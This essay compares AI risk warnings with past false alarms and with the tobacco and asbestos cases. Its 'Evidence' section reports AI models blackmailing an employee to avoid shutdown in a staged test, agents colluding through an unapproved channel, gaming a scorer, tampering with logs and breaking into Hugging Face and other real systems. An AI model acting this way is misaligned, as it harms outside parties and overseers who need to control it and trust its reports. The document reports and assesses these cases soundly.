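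The evidence since then is mostly reassuring. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 63 articles for the World Health Organization. Phone users were 1.01 times as likely as other people to develop glioma, a type of brain tumour, with a margin of error from 0.89 to 1.13, and the risk did not rise with years of use. The reviewers concluded with moderate certainty that phones probably do not cause brain tumours. If phones raised the risk of glioma by half after ten years, the increase should appear in national cancer statistics, but it does not. *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* reports that American rates of most brain tumours stayed stable between 2000 and 2021, while phone subscriptions rose to 361 million.

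Some researchers still disagree. A 2025 review of animal studies reported strong evidence that radiofrequency radiation causes brain and heart tumours in rats. *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026), from Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, reports that German government scientists reanalysed the data and rated the evidence as weak. The reviewers conceded many of the errors but defended their method. ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026) describes large experiments in the two countries, published in January 2026, that found no significant increase in tumours. With 70 rats in each group, the experiments could have missed a small increase in a rare cancer.

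Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*, raise the problem of latency, which also hid the harm from asbestos. They put the latency of brain tumours at around 30 years, so almost every brain tumour patient studied so far must already have had a hidden tumour when they first used a phone. Phones could not have started those tumours, but Kundi and Hutter propose that phone use might make them grow faster. In September 2026 the US health department asked the public and experts for evidence on wireless radiation (HHS 2026), which reopened the question politically but added no data.

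On current evidence, the fear of brain tumours looks unfounded. But where officials only advised caution, it would not count as a regulatory false positive, because the definition requires a regulation. The case would move from "undecided" to "unregulated alarm", and the published total of regulatory false positives would still be four.

### What unfounded alarms have cost

#### Swine flu

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new strain of influenza resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Experts believed that a new strain always led to a major epidemic, and according to one theory, epidemics came every eleven years and another was nearly due. The specialists President Gerald Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the entire population. Ford said he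 preferred to "gamble on the side of caution", and Congress provided $135 million.

A member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the disease spread. The committee never openly discussed the idea. By some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected it during a break because distributing the doses would take too long. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms, and the researchers concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary.

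The programme vaccinated about 40 million of 200 million Americans. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. It affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme, and the epidemic never occurred. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, which cost the government about as much as the vaccinations had, for a total of around $225 million.

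The flu outbreaks of 1957 and 1968 killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, a 3% to 6% chance of an epidemic would have justified spending $225 million. If it could have prevented only half the loss, the chance would have had to be twice as high. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was an overreaction, given what scientists knew. The failure to consider stockpiling the vaccine is harder to defend, since holding it until a second outbreak might have spared people the injuries.

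#### Vaccines and autism

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, and in 2004 ten of his co-authors withdrew their support for the finding. By then fewer British parents were vaccinating their children, leaving more children exposed to measles.

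Health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, so Hansen and Tickner class the scare as an unregulated alarm. That makes sense in a study of government precaution, but parents acted on the alarm without any regulation, so a count of the damage done by false alarms would have to include the scare.

#### Black holes, famine and the millennium bug

In 2008, a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, arguing that it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had already examined and rejected the idea, and the collider started up. Unlike most alarms in the 88-case review, this one warned of the end of the world, but it did little harm because experts in the field did not support it.

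Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised the theory that overpopulation would bring mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s. Ben Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) that food is far more abundant today than when Ehrlich made the prediction. Fear of overpopulation encouraged coercive policies, including India's mass sterilisation campaign in the mid-1970s, though Ehrlich's book was only one of many influences.

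The millennium bug, or Y2K, is harder to classify. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that systems would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent billions on repairs, and very little went wrong. The fault was real, and programmers had been fixing it for more than a decade, though people often cite Y2K as a panic. The quiet New Year alone fits a successful repair and an exaggerated danger equally well. To find out how much harm the repairs prevented, someone would have to compare repaired systems with similar unrepaired ones.

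### Do predictions of doom follow a pattern?

Landau-Taylor argues that predictions of technological doom share a life cycle. In the 1860s a few intellectuals worried that coal would run out and end industrial civilisation, but the public took little notice. Popular fear began after the First World War, when politicians and writers expected new weapons to destroy civilisation. After 1945 people feared worldwide radioactive fallout, then overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter (smoke from burning cities blocking the sun), global warming and, most recently, AI.

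In Landau-Taylor's account, each alarm begins with intellectuals making a sound argument that some extreme would be fatal. A few then use weaker assumptions to describe how it could happen within a decade or two. Journalists and activists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, usually though nobody has refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor thinks people who warn about AI are also moving from "possible" to "soon" without justification.

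Some items on the list are poor examples of failed alarms. Landau-Taylor notes that wealthy countries required cleaner industry in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that destroyed ozone. The predicted harm may not have happened because governments acted on the warnings. Hansen and Tickner count ozone loss, acid rain and global warming as real risks. The absence of a nuclear war is also no evidence of how bad one would be.

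Seven failures would also not be conclusive. If each of the seven earlier predictions had an independent one-in-ten chance of coming true, all seven would fail 48% of the time. The record is therefore evidence against the view that such predictions are usually right, but only weak evidence against a 10% risk. It is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody would be left to record a prediction of extinction that came true. This does not apply to predictions of famine or collapse, because those events would leave survivors.

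In the Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time and says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. The pattern of past alarms is a reason to check with particular care any claim that a possible danger will arrive soon, but it can't replace that check.

*The Doomers Were Right* (2025), by the blogger algon33, had made a different argument against the idea of a long line of failed prophets. It argues that machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee houses did breed revolution, and books did make people value memorisation less. People now mock these warnings, it says, though each was partly correct. The post concedes that the prophets exaggerated and often got the details wrong, and that the benefits were worth the losses. It also states some doubtful causal claims as fact, such as that television and the internet destroyed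 people's ability to read complex works.

A warning can be right about the kind of harm but wrong about its size. Counts like Mazur's, which sort warnings into valid and invalid, lose that information. This distinction matters for present harms from AI, such as lost jobs, because a forecast of mass unemployment could prove exaggerated and still describe something painful for many people. However, it does little to support a forecast of human extinction.

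### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

A more specific charge is that people have already raised false alarms about AI itself. Jones (2026) argues in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, that the industry exaggerates its products' dangers to advertise their power. Jones was responding to two Anthropic researchers, one who had resigned over fears of extinction and another who put the chance of it at 10%. Jones cares about AI's everyday harms, such as copyright theft, and worries that exaggerated claims leave the public unsure what to believe.

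Several of Jones's examples are promises, not alarms. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and Elon Musk once expected people on Mars within ten. These are good grounds for doubting technology executives' timetables, including those for superintelligence, but they don't show that a superintelligent system would be safe.

Many supposed false alarms about earlier models were calls for caution rather than predictions of disaster. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 because it was worried about misuse, such as disinformation, but people now recall the delay as a warning of doom. Neither the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause nor that year's short statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war gave a date for a catastrophe.

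Calls for caution can still be mistaken. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit group, proposed outside audits and other strict requirements for models that it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations in training. Llama 2, which Meta had already released for anyone to download, was above that level. The threshold was too low, and although the proposal was not a failed prediction, mistakes of this kind make later warnings easier to dismiss.

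Repeated warnings can also lose credibility even if no single one is refuted. Suppose one person gives every new model a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and another gives it 0.1%. After one harmless release, the evidence favours the second person by a factor of only 1.1. After twenty, the factor is about eight. This is evidence against anyone who issued such a warning about each model. It is much weaker evidence against people who warn about far more capable future systems, because the releases so far did not test their claim.

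Forecasts that give dates are easier to check. The scenario *AI 2027* was named for the year its authors thought artificial general intelligence was most likely to arrive, but their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032, and they later added a note at the top to say so. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043.

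## How closely does AI resemble tobacco and asbestos?

The doctors who warned about cigarettes and asbestos could count patients, but nobody can check a forecast like Hinton's until its date arrives. Some of the harm already blamed on AI is fairly similar to the harm from tobacco and asbestos. The risk of losing control of AI resembles those cases mainly in who holds the information.

### Evidence

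Researchers could measure the harm from asbestos and smoking because they could compare the people who died with those who survived. Extinction would leave no survivors, so researchers have to look for AI behavior that could lead to a catastrophe.

Until recently, most evidence of this kind came from staged tests. In one, Anthropic gave its model Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude found messages showing that the company was about to shut it down, and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair. It threatened to expose him. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that almost all the popular models Anthropic tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reviewed several results like this in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*,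 which the state's governor requested, and thought that none was likely to show an immediate risk.

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety group. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. They spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to METR, about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

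*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

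Loss of control would require AI systems to act against human intentions and people to be unable to stop them. The 2026 incidents are direct evidence that AI systems can act against their developers' intentions on other people's computers. They don't show that people can't stop such systems, and OpenAI deactivated the main model involved. The incidents are more like Wynder's 1953 experiment on mice than the studies of patients. That experiment showed that cigarette tar could cause cancer, but not how many smokers would die of it.

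The incidents also don't show how often AI systems misbehave. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many times agents ran without trouble. OpenAI may have made cheating unusually likely in its test by instructing the agents to hack. Readers on the forum LessWrong also cite an estimate from the *Brief independent investigation* that the intended method could not work on 30% to 40% of the target programs.

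Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments can act on predictions as well as on observed harm. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. But that prediction rested on well-tested physics, and no comparable theory exists for advanced AI. Their example of climate change is closer to the case of AI. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. Those researchers, however, were forecasting a gradual change that later temperature records could confirm. Forecasts of human extinction from AI cannot be checked in this way, although forecasts of AI capabilities can be compared with results.

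### When companies announce the danger

Cigarette makers denied for decades that their product killed people, but several leaders of AI companies say theirs might. In a November 2025 CBS interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI companies could end up like cigarette companies, which knew about dangers and did not talk about them.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril argues that these warnings also serve the industry. Tobacco companies asked for more research into harm that was already happening, whereas AI companies, in this account, draw attention away from present harm such as discrimination and deepfakes by talking about future catastrophe. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed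 it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction and then praised voluntary rules designed by American companies. Months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

These events are consistent with a strategy, but ordinary lobbying over costs could also have weakened the law. Kayser-Bril suspects that executives noticed how well the story worked, rather than planning it at a secret meeting. He also points out that technology companies still use the older method elsewhere. In a 2026 trial over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products.

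Other critics suggest different motives. Rogelberg (2026) reports that Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of wanting regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks that extinction warnings advertise the technology's power, whether or not the speaker intends this. He accepts that the risk could also be real.

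In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that all these stories are false. His best evidence is that some leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Others gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside.

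For this he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. By his account, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports somewhat lower figures from the 2023 survey, in which 1,321 researchers answered one version of the question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Another version of the question produced a median of 10%, so wording may explain part of the difference between the two years.

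Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead author. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, but the invitation did not mention risk, and researchers in universities and in industry both gave medians of at least 5%. Even those who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%. That makes bias less of a concern, but it also means that many answers were not based on much study. The survey supports Alexander's claim that concern is common outside the companies, but it is poor evidence of how large the danger is. AI Impacts calls the answers rough estimates.

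Alexander makes a good case that many of the warnings are sincere. But Kayser-Bril could still be right about their effect, because even a sincere warning about extinction can draw attention away from discrimination.

People in the AI industry also disagree publicly about its risks, whereas the cigarette makers agreed at the Plaza Hotel to take a common position. Jensen Huang complains of alarmism, and LeCun, who runs an AI company, is not worried about extinction. But 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to help create ways to slow AI development if necessary.

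A company's warning deserves more weight when acting on it would hurt the company's business. In an essay covered by the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing and said governments should be able to stop the release of dangerous models. Such rules could delay Anthropic's own products, though they might burden smaller competitors more. In a letter quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the British politician Darren Jones wrote that governments must step in whether the warnings reflect real danger or "marketing hype".

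### Who holds the information

AI companies, like the cigarette makers, know the most about the dangers of their own products, and Bommasani and colleagues draw their main lesson from this similarity. In 1966 American cigarette packets carried only one line saying that smoking might be hazardous, and companies fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. Their report recommends that AI companies disclose more about their testing, that outsiders verify these disclosures, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

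The report states that it is not suggesting AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives. It notes that many of them have called for transparency and published safety plans, but that it is too early to know whether they will keep to them. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's lead writers, also led the 2024 article that asked for strong evidence before highly committal policy. People on both sides of that dispute can therefore accept the lesson about transparency.

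The Hugging Face investigation shows how far disclosure had gone by August 2026. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. In a statement reposted by beSpacific, they wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Readers on LessWrong objected that OpenAI had restricted the investigators to one week of activity and seven questions, and had not let them query the main model. The investigators had more access than the asbestos companies gave Irving Selikoff, but much less than plane crash investigators can normally demand.

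Companies also influence what outside researchers study. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) argue that large technology companies have used university funding, as the tobacco industry did, to look socially responsible, influence universities' decisions, steer scientists' questions and find sympathetic academics. But cigarette makers funded research largely to maintain doubt about whether smoking was harmful, whereas technology companies have many other reasons to fund computer science, including recruiting staff and improving products. A grant alone is therefore weaker evidence of manufactured doubt in AI than it was in tobacco.

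No AI company document that has become public appears to match the 1969 tobacco memo on doubt. Alexander quotes a milder example from the *New Yorker*. In 2017 Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, presented a plan for AI laboratories to cooperate and avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now the company's president, kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. If the account is accurate, it shows commercial ambition taking priority over a safety proposal, but not a plan to mislead the public about evidence.

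The lack of such a document proves little so far, because it took lawsuits to open the cigarette makers' files. Similar lawsuits against AI companies have begun. In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### Timing and reversibility

The harm from asbestos stayed hidden for decades because the diseases it causes are slow to appear, whereas AI failures can come to light much sooner. METR and Redwood published their findings about six weeks after the week they investigated, while asbestos workers waited more than thirty years after Deane's warning for the first regulations.

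But slow diseases gave governments time to correct their mistakes. A late ban on asbestos could not help people who had already inhaled the fibres, but it protected those who would have inhaled them later, whereas an extinction would leave nobody to protect. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an AI safety organisation, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. If Christiano is right, waiting for the kind of evidence doctors had against tobacco would mean waiting too long.

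Loss of control could also be gradual, though. AI systems might cause a series of increasingly serious accidents. Each would give governments a warning and a chance to respond, but they might not act. Bommasani and colleagues describe the worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released in 1988 to count the machines on the internet. He could not stop it, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them. The internet recovered, but the weaknesses that the worm exploited remained because people had already built so much on the original design.

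Bommasani and colleagues also note that people can reduce their risk by not smoking, but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. Asbestos is the better comparison in this respect, because it also killed people who only lived near the mines.

### The cost of caution

Restricting cigarettes deprived smokers of some pleasure and companies of some profit. Restricting asbestos was harder because asbestos prevented fires. The possible benefits of AI are much larger, so delaying it could mean giving up much more.

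Amodei has said that AI could help cure most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and compress a century of medical progress into five or ten years. He sells AI, and his forecasts are no easier to verify than forecasts of extinction, so a fair comparison requires equal suspicion of both.

Even so, a rough calculation shows why people who take extinction seriously will accept a delay that leads to many deaths. Suppose delaying advanced AI by a year meant that 10 million people died whom faster medical progress would have saved. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 800, or 0.125 percentage points. If 100 million people died, it would have to reduce the chance by more than 1.25 points.

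The calculation assumes that delay would reduce the risk. It might not if companies spent the year making the same mistakes, or if less careful developers caught up. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. China has called the American companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An American cigarette ban would have protected American smokers whatever other countries did, but a pause in one country would not protect it from AI systems built elsewhere.

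Precautions do not always delay a technology. Bommasani and colleagues point to seat belts, which the United States required in new cars from 1968 over the industry's opposition. Belts saved thousands of lives a year and did not stop cars from carrying people. Outside testing and incident reporting might likewise cause little delay for AI, but nobody has yet shown that such measures would be enough to prevent loss of control.

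### Lawsuits over chatbots

The two precedents fit best where AI may already have hurt particular people. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) counts more than 20 other pending lawsuits against OpenAI and reports that Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, has settled claims against it. Courts have refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, a law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post.

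Cases of self-harm linked to chatbots have identifiable victims, a product and company records. A court can order a company to hand over its safety tests and its staff's emails, as happened in the tobacco litigation. Researchers could also use Doll and Hill's 1950 method, comparing the chatbot use of young people who had harmed themselves with that of similar young people who had not. Conversation logs would be more reliable than the patients' memories of smoking that Doll and Hill relied on, but the companies hold the logs.

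So far, the evidence against chatbots is weaker than the evidence against smoking was in 1950. Florida's claims are allegations. Suicide has many causes, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some users would have killed themselves anyway. Distressed people may also turn to chatbots more often, which would produce a correlation even if chatbots did no harm. But careful studies could settle these questions. A finding that chatbots had harmed children would be a good reason to regulate them, but it would be almost no evidence about the chance of human extinction.

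### Tobacco as an argument against using AI

People who oppose adopting AI also cite the tobacco industry. *We've been here before!* (Guest, 2026) argues that AI companies are misleading the public to sell their products, as tobacco companies did, and that universities should not adopt AI uncritically. Guest points out that tobacco companies still fund medical research and have bought companies that make treatments for diseases that smoking causes. The essay also quotes an older warning from the Soviet space programme that people who only monitor automatic systems lose the skills they need when those systems fail. That harm would build up slowly, more like asbestosis than a sudden loss of control.

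Guest sees "no reason to assume the AI industry is different" from other industries that lied. But like lists of past panics, the argument relies on chosen examples, which don't establish a base rate.

Amodei, Kayser-Bril and Guest all cite the tobacco industry, but for different purposes. Amodei urges AI companies to talk about catastrophic risk, while Kayser-Bril argues that such talk distracts from present harm. Guest wants universities to resist AI, which Amodei's company sells. All three agree that companies should not be the only judges of their own products, but the tobacco precedent cannot show which of AI's dangers matters most.
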